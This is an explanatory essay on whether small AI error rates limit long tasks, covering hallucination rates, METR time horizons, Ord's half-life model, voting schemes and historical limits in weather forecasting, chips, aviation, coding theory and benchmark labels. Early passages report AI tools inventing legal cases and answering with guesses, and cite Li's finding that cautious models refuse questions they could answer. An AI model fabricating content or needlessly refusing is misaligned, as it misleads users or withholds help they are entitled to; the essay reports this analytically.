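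The assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions. Gemini did far worse than the other three, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Errors were still common but became less so, at least over those few months.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court decisions about filings that contain material made up by AI, typically cases that never existed. The list passed a thousand entries in 2026. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, so the list can't show whether the share with made-up material is rising. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested AI research tools sold to lawyers and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, even though the tools searched legal databases before answering.

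### Missing knowledge and the decision to guess

A model gets a short factual question wrong when it lacks the fact and answers anyway. Missing knowledge is hard to fix with better training unless the model is also made larger. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models about increasingly obscure facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a minor institution. Across 93 models of known size, the share of right answers rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters.

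Release date made almost no difference to how accurately models of a given size recalled facts. Researchers have found that newer models match the general ability of much larger old ones. If the same were true of factual recall, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. This looks like a ceiling on what a model of a given size can recall, which is consistent with Guo and Li's argument about memory.

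How often a model guesses is much easier to change. Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro, but the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%. At least 18 of those 40 points were therefore guesses that the model could have withheld while losing almost no right answers. The 4% hallucination rate of the Gemini 4 models suggests that most of the remaining wrong answers can be eliminated too, though perhaps with a greater loss of right ones. Li warns that a cautious model may refuse questions it could have answered, in some cases enough to hide tens of percentage points of what it knows.

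Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about ones the researchers had made up. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the made-up ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure real work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make an answer seem possible but too few for the model to get it right.

Unsupported citations don't fit this division well. When a model finds the right paper but misreports it, it has the information it needs and fails at reading and checking. The shared package names are another kind of error, since the models seem to have learned a wrong pattern and don't usually indicate uncertainty in the middle of a line of code.

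## Small errors in long tasks

In a long task, such as writing a large program, one wrong step can ruin everything that depends on it, whereas a mistake on a single factual question spoils only that answer. Some critics therefore argue that even a small error rate limits the length of the tasks AI can do.

### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of this argument at a New York University debate in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". LLM stands for large language model, and an autoregressive one writes one token at a time, choosing each in light of all the earlier ones. Suppose every token has a chance e of leading the answer astray, and the model can never get back on track. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

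(1 − e)^n

If a model has an independent chance e of making an error at each step, its chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)^n, whatever the size of the steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps a model completes without an error half the time, which is about 0.69/e when e is small.

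| Error per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The formula alone does not imply a ceiling. At any error rate above zero, the model will probably fail at tasks beyond some length, but cutting the error per step by a factor of ten makes that length about ten times greater. A ceiling would require a minimum error rate. If the error per step could never fall below 0.1%, for example, no model would succeed at least half the time on tasks longer than about 693 steps. LeCun's argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that e will stop falling, and even then it would limit only one method.

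The error rate e is also easy to overestimate. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers. If 80% of its answers are right, then at most about one token in 45,000 can be an error it never recovers from. Either the model makes errors extremely rarely, or it recovers from most of them.

### Small gains per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to argue for optimism. Suppose developers keep halving the error per step, so that accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75% and 99.875%. On a test of single steps, this looks like a plateau. But the length of task that the model completes half the time doubles with each improvement, from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. The formula doesn't predict whether errors will keep halving, but it shows that a flattening score on short tasks is poor evidence that progress on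 long ones is ending.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect at a single step.

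The researchers also measured how many words leading models could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of this table shows the error rate per step that the formula would imply.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

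These models' accuracy per step ranges only from 99.81% to 99.99%, but GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long as Gemini could. Writing out the reasoning made an even bigger difference. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100.

### Errors that lead to more errors

LeCun's formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before. Results from the running-total task contradict this. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors on the first turn but failed half the time within 15 turns, which requires getting at least 4.5% of turns wrong on average. Its accuracy must have fallen as it went on.

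To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even after a history with no errors, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Very large models, with over 200 billion parameters, hardly had this problem. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, and making them larger didn't help. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

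The flaw survived a large increase in scale, but when the researchers tested Qwen3 models that reason before answering, accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. A critic who had tested only the earlier models could have called the flaw built in. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, may have made the Qwen3 models less prone to just continuing the text. They also suggest that each turn is closer to a fresh start because the models' input leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns. In ordinary models, removing all but the latest turns from the input also reduced the problem.

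A long task can be harder from the start, before the model has made any mistakes. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two open reasoning models. Each model did the same steps twice, once as the whole task and once as the first half of a task with twice as many steps. In every experiment, average accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

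These results mean that long tasks are harder than the formula predicts. But the formula also assumes that a model can't repair an error, which makes long tasks look harder than they are. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but later notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

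METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), contains some evidence that models were learning to recover from mistakes. METR's researchers read records of failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by a later model. The older model tended to repeat an action that hadn't worked, while the later one was much better at adapting. Models still struggled in settings that gave no clear feedback.

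However, telling a model to check its work is not enough. When Sinha and colleagues had models recalculate the whole running total on each turn, some did better at first but soon ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Ord's half-life

Real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, which was only 15 minutes for the same model.

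Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of LeCun's formula fitted METR's results well. In Ord's model, an AI agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its time horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

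Ord's model also predicts horizons at higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives 19 minutes, fairly close to the measured 15. The 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, which is less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

High reliability should therefore still arrive, but later. At METR's original rate of progress, with horizons doubling every seven months, an agent would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after reaching 50%, and 99% about four years after reaching 50%. Each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take two more years. These estimates hold only while the trend lasts.

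People's results in METR's data didn't follow the same curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them about a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also gave a more ordinary explanation, that the data mixed people of different ability and the best of them accounted for most of the successes on long tasks.

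### Time horizons up to November 2026

Time horizons have kept rising, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. They should have levelled off if a permanent error rate per step were holding AI back. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

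The rise from 59 minutes to 27 hours took 20 months. If Ord's model held throughout, the chance of failing per minute of human work would have fallen from about 1.2% to 0.04%. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but it is hard to reconcile with any error floor near the level of early 2025.

The 80% horizons have also risen, though they remain much shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR results posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The best model at one point in 2026 had reached an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. METR's original paper found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. So users who need reliability had to wait longer for it, but reliability was still improving.

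Much higher reliability is harder to assess, and METR said it had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon confidently. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The true figure may well be lower, since GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while Ord's model predicts 44. An agent can therefore do impressive work lasting days and still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised on a half-hour task that has to be done correctly.

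### What the curves can and cannot show

By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as saying that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", which would mean an agent is less likely to fail in the tenth hour than in the first. But Zhao showed that METR's success curves can't establish this, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task, the chance of failure per hour is constant. The average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 72% success at one hour would fall to 7% at eight. The agent appears steadier on long tasks only because nearly all its successes on them come from the easy half.

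Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations, because agents should repeatedly succeed at an easy task and repeatedly fail at a hard one. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks, and found that the risk of failure rises during a task. This correction assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao's experiments contradict this assumption, at least for the artificial tasks they used. So we still don't know whether agents on METR's tasks become more or less likely to fail as they work.

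Other critics have questioned the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

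These criticisms make any single horizon less trustworthy but are little evidence of a ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian said they did not challenge the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and adjusted the scale, their results were almost identical to METR's.

A more serious limitation is the kind of work METR measured. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), all the original tasks involved software engineering or research and could be scored automatically. Automatic scoring makes it easier to train models on similar tasks and easier for an agent to notice its mistakes.

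### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

An agent doesn't need to get every step right if the system around it can correct its mistakes. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a machine can perform long calculations reliably even if its parts sometimes fail. His method had several parts do each operation and take a majority vote, repeatedly, before errors could build up. The parts that count the votes can also fail, so with three-way votes the method works only if each of those parts fails less than one time in six and the failures are independent.

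Suppose three copies of a model attempt the same step, and each is wrong 1% of the time. The majority is wrong in two cases:

- Exactly two copies are wrong, with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.0297%.
- All three are wrong, with probability 0.01³ = 0.0001%.

The total is about 0.03%, so tripling the computation cuts the error rate by a factor of 34. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that wrong copies always agree with each other. If they gave different wrong answers, none of those answers would win the vote.

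| Copies per step | Error per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million |

Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, each further nine of reliability takes 100 times the effort. Here, two more copies add about one and a half nines. LeCun's formula still applies, but e is now the error rate of the whole system, and a designer can make it as small as needed without improving the model.

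### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Leading models working alone could usually solve it with five or six disks, but almost always failed with many more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

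The researchers divided the puzzle into single moves and had several fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, propose each one. Each copy received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system accepted the first proposal to lead every other by three votes. It discarded any response that was very long or in the wrong format, because those were signs of an unreliable answer. The system completed every move correctly.

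If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per attempt, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. Each extra vote helps so much that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long needs only slightly more voting per step.

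Dividing the task into small steps was essential. If each copy had to make many moves before the vote, it would rarely get them all right, and the cost of running the model would grow exponentially with the number of moves. Giving each step to a fresh copy also avoided self-conditioning, since no copy saw a long record of earlier mistakes.

The experiment refutes the claim that a model with a persistent error rate must fail on very long tasks, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary work. The researchers supplied the strategy, and they said they had tested a system's ability to carry out a plan, not to invent one. Every step also had one expected answer, and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle perfectly.

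### Where voting fails

Voting among copies of a model can't remove a mistake that most of them make. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of steps, and on a tenth of those every copy gives the same wrong answer. More votes can't reduce the error rate below 0.1%, so the system has at best a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. This is a real floor on the error rate, but it applies only to that model and that way of asking. A different model might not make the same mistakes.

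Meyerson and colleagues found some shared errors even in their simple puzzle. The system needed 18 rounds of voting for one move. Before they discarded suspicious responses, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. To reduce these errors, they suggest rewording the question for each copy or mixing different models. Mixing models won't always work, since all five of Churilov's models invented some of the same package names.

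Shared mistakes seem common in longer tasks too. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent and METR's fitted success rates were right, this should have happened about 60% of the time, but it happened 83% of the time. Many failures are therefore not random, and a vote among several attempts at the whole task would often repeat them.

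Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its accuracy to 23%. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly on their running-total task, and much less than step-by-step reasoning did.

A quick, reliable check is much more powerful than a vote. If a computer can check whether an answer is correct, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof, the right answer has to appear only once. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts then has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 44 attempts.

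Both methods work less well without such a check. Two good business plans will not match word for word, so a system can't count identical answers. Another model could judge whether the plans agree, but it may make the same mistakes. Some work may also be hard to divide into small steps. And if the overall plan for a task is wrong, a system can carry out a million steps perfectly and still produce something useless.

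Progress looks less certain on work of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work. METR's November 2026 tests included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

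## Cases where the limit was real

Speech recognition and translation improved past the levels where critics expected them to stop, but other technologies have reached real limits. In weather forecasting, chip design and communication, scientists described the limit years or decades before engineers came near it. It is harder to explain why aircraft stopped getting faster, because physics, cost and law all contributed.

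### Why forecasts should fail after about two weeks

A weather forecast starts from measurements with small errors, and these errors grow as the forecast looks further ahead. Growth alone doesn't set a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts can be useful. If errors always doubled in two days, each halving of the initial error would add two days of useful forecast, and better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely.

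In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small atmospheric motions, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms and spread to larger and larger scales. Better instruments leave errors only at smaller scales, where they grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less time than the last.

For example, suppose errors take five days to spread from motions half the size of a storm to the storm itself, and each step down to motions half as large takes 63% as long, as in one standard theory of turbulence. The time until even the tiniest errors ruin the forecast is then

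5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 + … = 13.5 days

The sum never exceeds 13.5 days, however many terms it has, so no instrument could extend the forecast beyond that. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, though many people use the phrase for ordinary chaos.

Lorenz's argument works only if small motions have enough energy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that there might be no limit if energy fell off steeply enough at small scales. They cite increasing evidence that errors in the real atmosphere do grow the way his argument requires.

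The two-week figure is less secure than the argument for a limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model and extrapolated from that rate. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that affect the figure.

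Forecasters are still well short of the limit. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts had gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Zhang and colleagues put the useful range at about ten days, up from seven days thirty years before. They count a forecast as useful if its predicted departures from normal weather correlate at least 60% with the actual ones.

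To estimate how much further ahead weather could be forecast, Zhang and colleagues ran a leading physics-based model from starting conditions that differed by only a tenth of today's measurement errors. After 15 days, the forecasts differed about as much as randomly chosen weather for that time of year. One forecast missed a cold surge in northern Europe in January 2016 and put extreme cold in the United States instead. They concluded that starting data ten times as accurate would extend forecasts by up to five days. Other meteorologists disputed their methods, but *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) kept the five-day figure.

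At one day per decade, forecasters would take about fifty years to gain those five days. A ceiling on the whole field can therefore be real and still have little effect on progress for decades.

### Do AI forecasts go past the horizon?

The newest forecasting systems learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing such forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, their errors are 5% to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model for most quantities, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, they match the physics-based model's accuracy up to one day further ahead.

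Some scientists had thought that nobody could forecast the weather well from past data alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate applied to one method, in which a forecaster searches the records for a day like today and copies what came next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, and can apply what they learn from storms in one region to another.

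Vonich and Hakim tested whether Lorenz's horizon might also be further away than people thought. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They repeatedly compared each forecast with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts adjusted over 32 days, useful accuracy lasted 27.5 days.

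Nobody can make a real forecast this way, because the adjustments require knowledge of the weather the model is supposed to predict. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes rather than corrected errors in the starting data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They concluded that the adjustments had partly corrected the starting data and partly compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. In the adjustments' favour, all 732 forecasts improved, and the average adjustment formed a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation of air in the tropics.

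AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that even four recent models designed to represent uncertainty struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. Such errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. If the atmosphere really works like these models, the forecast horizon could be well beyond two weeks.

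Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose instead that the training data leave out the small, fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables, representing large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. When networks of the same design learned from all the variables at short intervals, their forecast errors were about seven times as large, and small errors grew rapidly, much as Lorenz described.

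Pangu-Weather follows a similar pattern. The version with 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps stays useful for 2.0 days and amplifies small errors much faster. Missing detail may not explain the whole difference, because the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps and each step can add an error.

If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, the absence of a butterfly effect in GraphCast is little evidence about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim could reply that their forecasts matched the real weather for almost four weeks, whatever the model left out. But they searched for those forecasts using the weather that had actually occurred. The case for some limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted is still strong, though exactly where it lies is uncertain.

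The horizon applies to forecasts of the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can still be useful beyond it by running many slightly different forecasts and reporting probabilities, or by predicting averages. Bauer and colleagues note that forecasters can predict changes in tropical sea temperature linked to El Niño three to four months ahead. That may be enough for a farmer who wants to know whether a season will be dry.

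### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

A processor's clock rate is the number of steps it takes per second. For decades it rose as engineers made transistors smaller. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard explained how this could continue without overheating the chip. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

capacitance × clock rate × voltage²

Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of 1.4. Its capacitance falls by the same factor, so they can raise the clock rate by that factor too and still halve the power each transistor uses. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip produces as much heat as before.

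If the voltage stays the same, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the one it replaces. Heat per unit of area then doubles every generation, and after five generations it is 32 times as high.

Voltage had to stop falling because a transistor never switches off completely. It turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and the lower the threshold, the more current leaks through when it should be off. At room temperature, each tenfold cut in this leakage requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts. That minimum depends on temperature, not size, so making transistors smaller doesn't lower it. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues point out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that Dennard had noted the problem in his original paper, about thirty years before it became serious.

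The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes a second limit that engineers reached at about the same time. The insulating layer inside a transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers got around this leakage in 2007 by changing the material. They had no similar way around the voltage limit, so voltages stayed near one volt.

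According to lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, the practical limit on clock rates has been about 4 GHz since 2006. The limit isn't absolute, since some desktop chips now reach about 6 GHz for short periods. But clock rates had been doubling with each generation of chips. If they had kept doubling even once every three years, they would be about 100 times as high in 2026 as in 2006.

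Computing improved by other routes. Horowitz and colleagues explained that two circuits running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed while using less power, because slower circuits need less energy per operation. They also recommended specialised hardware and better algorithms, which can cut the power needed for some tasks by orders of magnitude. Graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, later became standard for training language models.

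These routes don't help with every task. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous one, extra circuits don't speed it up, and the old limit on clock rates still matters.

### Why airliners fly no faster than in 1958

The airspeed record for crewed aircraft with engines that take in air has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, when an American spy plane, the SR-71, set it. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967, so the record doesn't mark a physical limit on how fast people can fly.

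Airliners are a better test because airlines have an obvious reason to offer shorter flights. Yet today's airliners cruise at 0.78 to 0.85 times the speed of sound, slower than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, according to MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85* (2026).

Below the speed of sound, fuel is the main reason airliners don't fly faster. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster takes 21% more energy, according to Slate. Slate puts fuel at about 35% of the cost of a flight and staff at 30%. Flying 10% faster therefore adds about 7.4% to the total cost in fuel and saves at most 2.7% in wages. On a flight of five and a half hours, the airline would pay nearly 5% more to save half an hour.

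Close to the speed of sound, shock waves form over the wings and create extra resistance, called wave drag, which the engines must continuously overcome (Code7700, *The Need for Speed*). MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, says that flying at twice the speed of sound takes four to five times as much fuel per passenger-mile. This makes supersonic flight expensive but still possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003.

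Law is the third part of the explanation. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. This removed many of the routes a supersonic airliner might have flown, so it probably discouraged companies from designing one. But the ban can't explain why airliners stay well below the speed of sound, or why no airline replaced Concorde on routes across the Atlantic, where the ban didn't apply.

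AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* reports that the nine Concordes still flying in 2003 were said to be profitable or at least breaking even, so Concorde's last years don't point to a simple failure either. The planes stopped flying because of a general downturn and the expected cost of maintaining a 1960s design that the manufacturer no longer wanted to support.

It may soon be easier to judge how much the ban mattered. In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing it with a noise standard, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). The US Department of Transportation says pilots can now fly in ways that prevent the boom from reaching the ground. If the rule takes effect and airlines still buy no supersonic planes, cost will be a better explanation than the ban.

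For now, the ceiling on airliner speed is practical. Physics determines how much extra fuel a faster plane needs, and airlines decide how fast to fly based on the price of that fuel and what passengers will pay.

### Shannon's limit on error-free communication

Communication engineers have the clearest example of a true ceiling. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send information reliably. For a common type of noise, the rate R in bits per second must satisfy

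R < W × log₂(1 + S/N)

where W is the channel's bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a limit of about 29,900 bits per second.

Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy, can make errors as rare as the user wants at transmission rates below the limit, but no method can do so above it. Shannon proved that such codes exist but didn't provide a practical one, so engineers knew how much improvement was possible long before they knew how to achieve it.

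In *Channel Coding* (2006), Costello and Forney describe how long this took. A typical system with no code needed about six times the minimum power to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000. For two decades, most researchers used algebra to design codes, trying to make the valid messages as different from one another as possible. By April 1971 progress seemed so slow that a speaker at a Florida workshop gave what people remember as the "coding is dead" talk.

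He was right, at most, about algebraic coding, which Costello and Forney suggest had reached the point of diminishing returns. Shannon's formula showed that codes still fell well short of the theoretical limit, and a different kind of decoder was already closing part of the gap. At the same workshop, the engineer Irwin Jacobs showed a small integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding.

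Algebraic decoders usually began by deciding whether each received bit was a 0 or a 1. This threw away useful information, because some bits arrive much more clearly than others. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and a colleague introduced turbo codes, which keep that information. The sender encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits in scrambled order. Two decoders then take turns estimating each bit, and each passes the other only the information it has added.

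After many rounds of decoding, turbo codes came within 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, so they needed about 17% more power than the minimum. NASA's standard code at the time needed about 45% more power than a turbo code of similar decoding complexity.

The success of turbo codes led researchers back to low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager had invented by 1962. These codes were too complex for the computers of the time, and most of the field forgot them for over thirty years. In simulations, improved versions eventually came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, which means they needed about 1% more power than the minimum. In theory, one design comes within 0.0045 decibels, or about 0.1%.

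Turbo codes also have an error floor. Below about one error in 100,000 bits, their error rate typically stops falling quickly as the signal gets stronger, because some valid messages are too similar to tell apart. Costello and Forney say that designers can lower this floor but can't remove it. The floor comes from turbo codes rather than the channel, and Shannon's theorem shows that other codes can do better.

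Shannon's limit still holds for every possible code. Engineers have nevertheless made communication far faster by changing the channel, using wider bands, more antennas and optical fibre, all of which raise the limit. They have also compressed data so that a film or a telephone call needs fewer bits.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Errors in an AI test can also limit a system's score without limiting the system itself. Researchers usually mark a model's answers against labels supplied by people, and some of those labels are wrong. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet, a famous image recognition test, about 6% were wrong.

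Tests of language models have the same problem. In 2024 Gema and colleagues had experts recheck questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% contained errors. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had an error. A year later FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test.

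If the answer key is wrong on 6% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the key's mistakes, so a score close to 100% suggests that it may have memorised the test.

Wrong labels can also hide progress. Suppose one model scores 90% on this test and its successor scores 93%, and both lose the full 6 points to wrong labels. Real mistakes have fallen by three-quarters, from 4% to 1%, but the share of answers marked wrong has fallen only from 10% to 7%.

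People can find this floor by rechecking the questions that the best models get "wrong", without studying the curve of scores. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is worth rechecking. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, since they can share a mistake, as they did when they invented the same software packages. Some questions are also ambiguous, such as a picture of two objects with only one accepted label. The remedy is to accept both answers or drop the question.

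### The five cases compared

| Case | Did anyone derive the limit without relying on the record of failures? | Has it held across methods? | What does it limit? | Have people reached the goal another way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes, though the two-week figure came from models | Yes for real forecasts; AI hindcasts dispute the distance | How far ahead people can predict a particular day's weather | Partly, with probabilities and seasonal averages |
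| Processor clocks | Yes, from the physics of leakage | Yes, for ordinary silicon transistors | Clock rate of a chip that mustn't overheat | Yes, with parallel and specialised chips |
| Airliner speed | Only in part; physics gives the fuel cost but not what people will pay | No, Concorde exceeded it | The speed at which flights make money | Hardly; airlines offered cheaper seats instead |
| Communication | Yes, by mathematical proof | Yes, for every possible code | Reliable bits per second at a given bandwidth and noise level | Yes, with better channels and compression |
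| Wrong labels | Yes, by rechecking the answers | Yes, for any model that answers correctly | The score on one test | Yes, by correcting the labels |

The weather, clock and communication limits each had an identified cause that didn't depend on the latest technology, and each applied to a measurable quantity. That quantity was also narrower than what people wanted. For example, they wanted faster computing, and a higher clock rate was only one way to get it.

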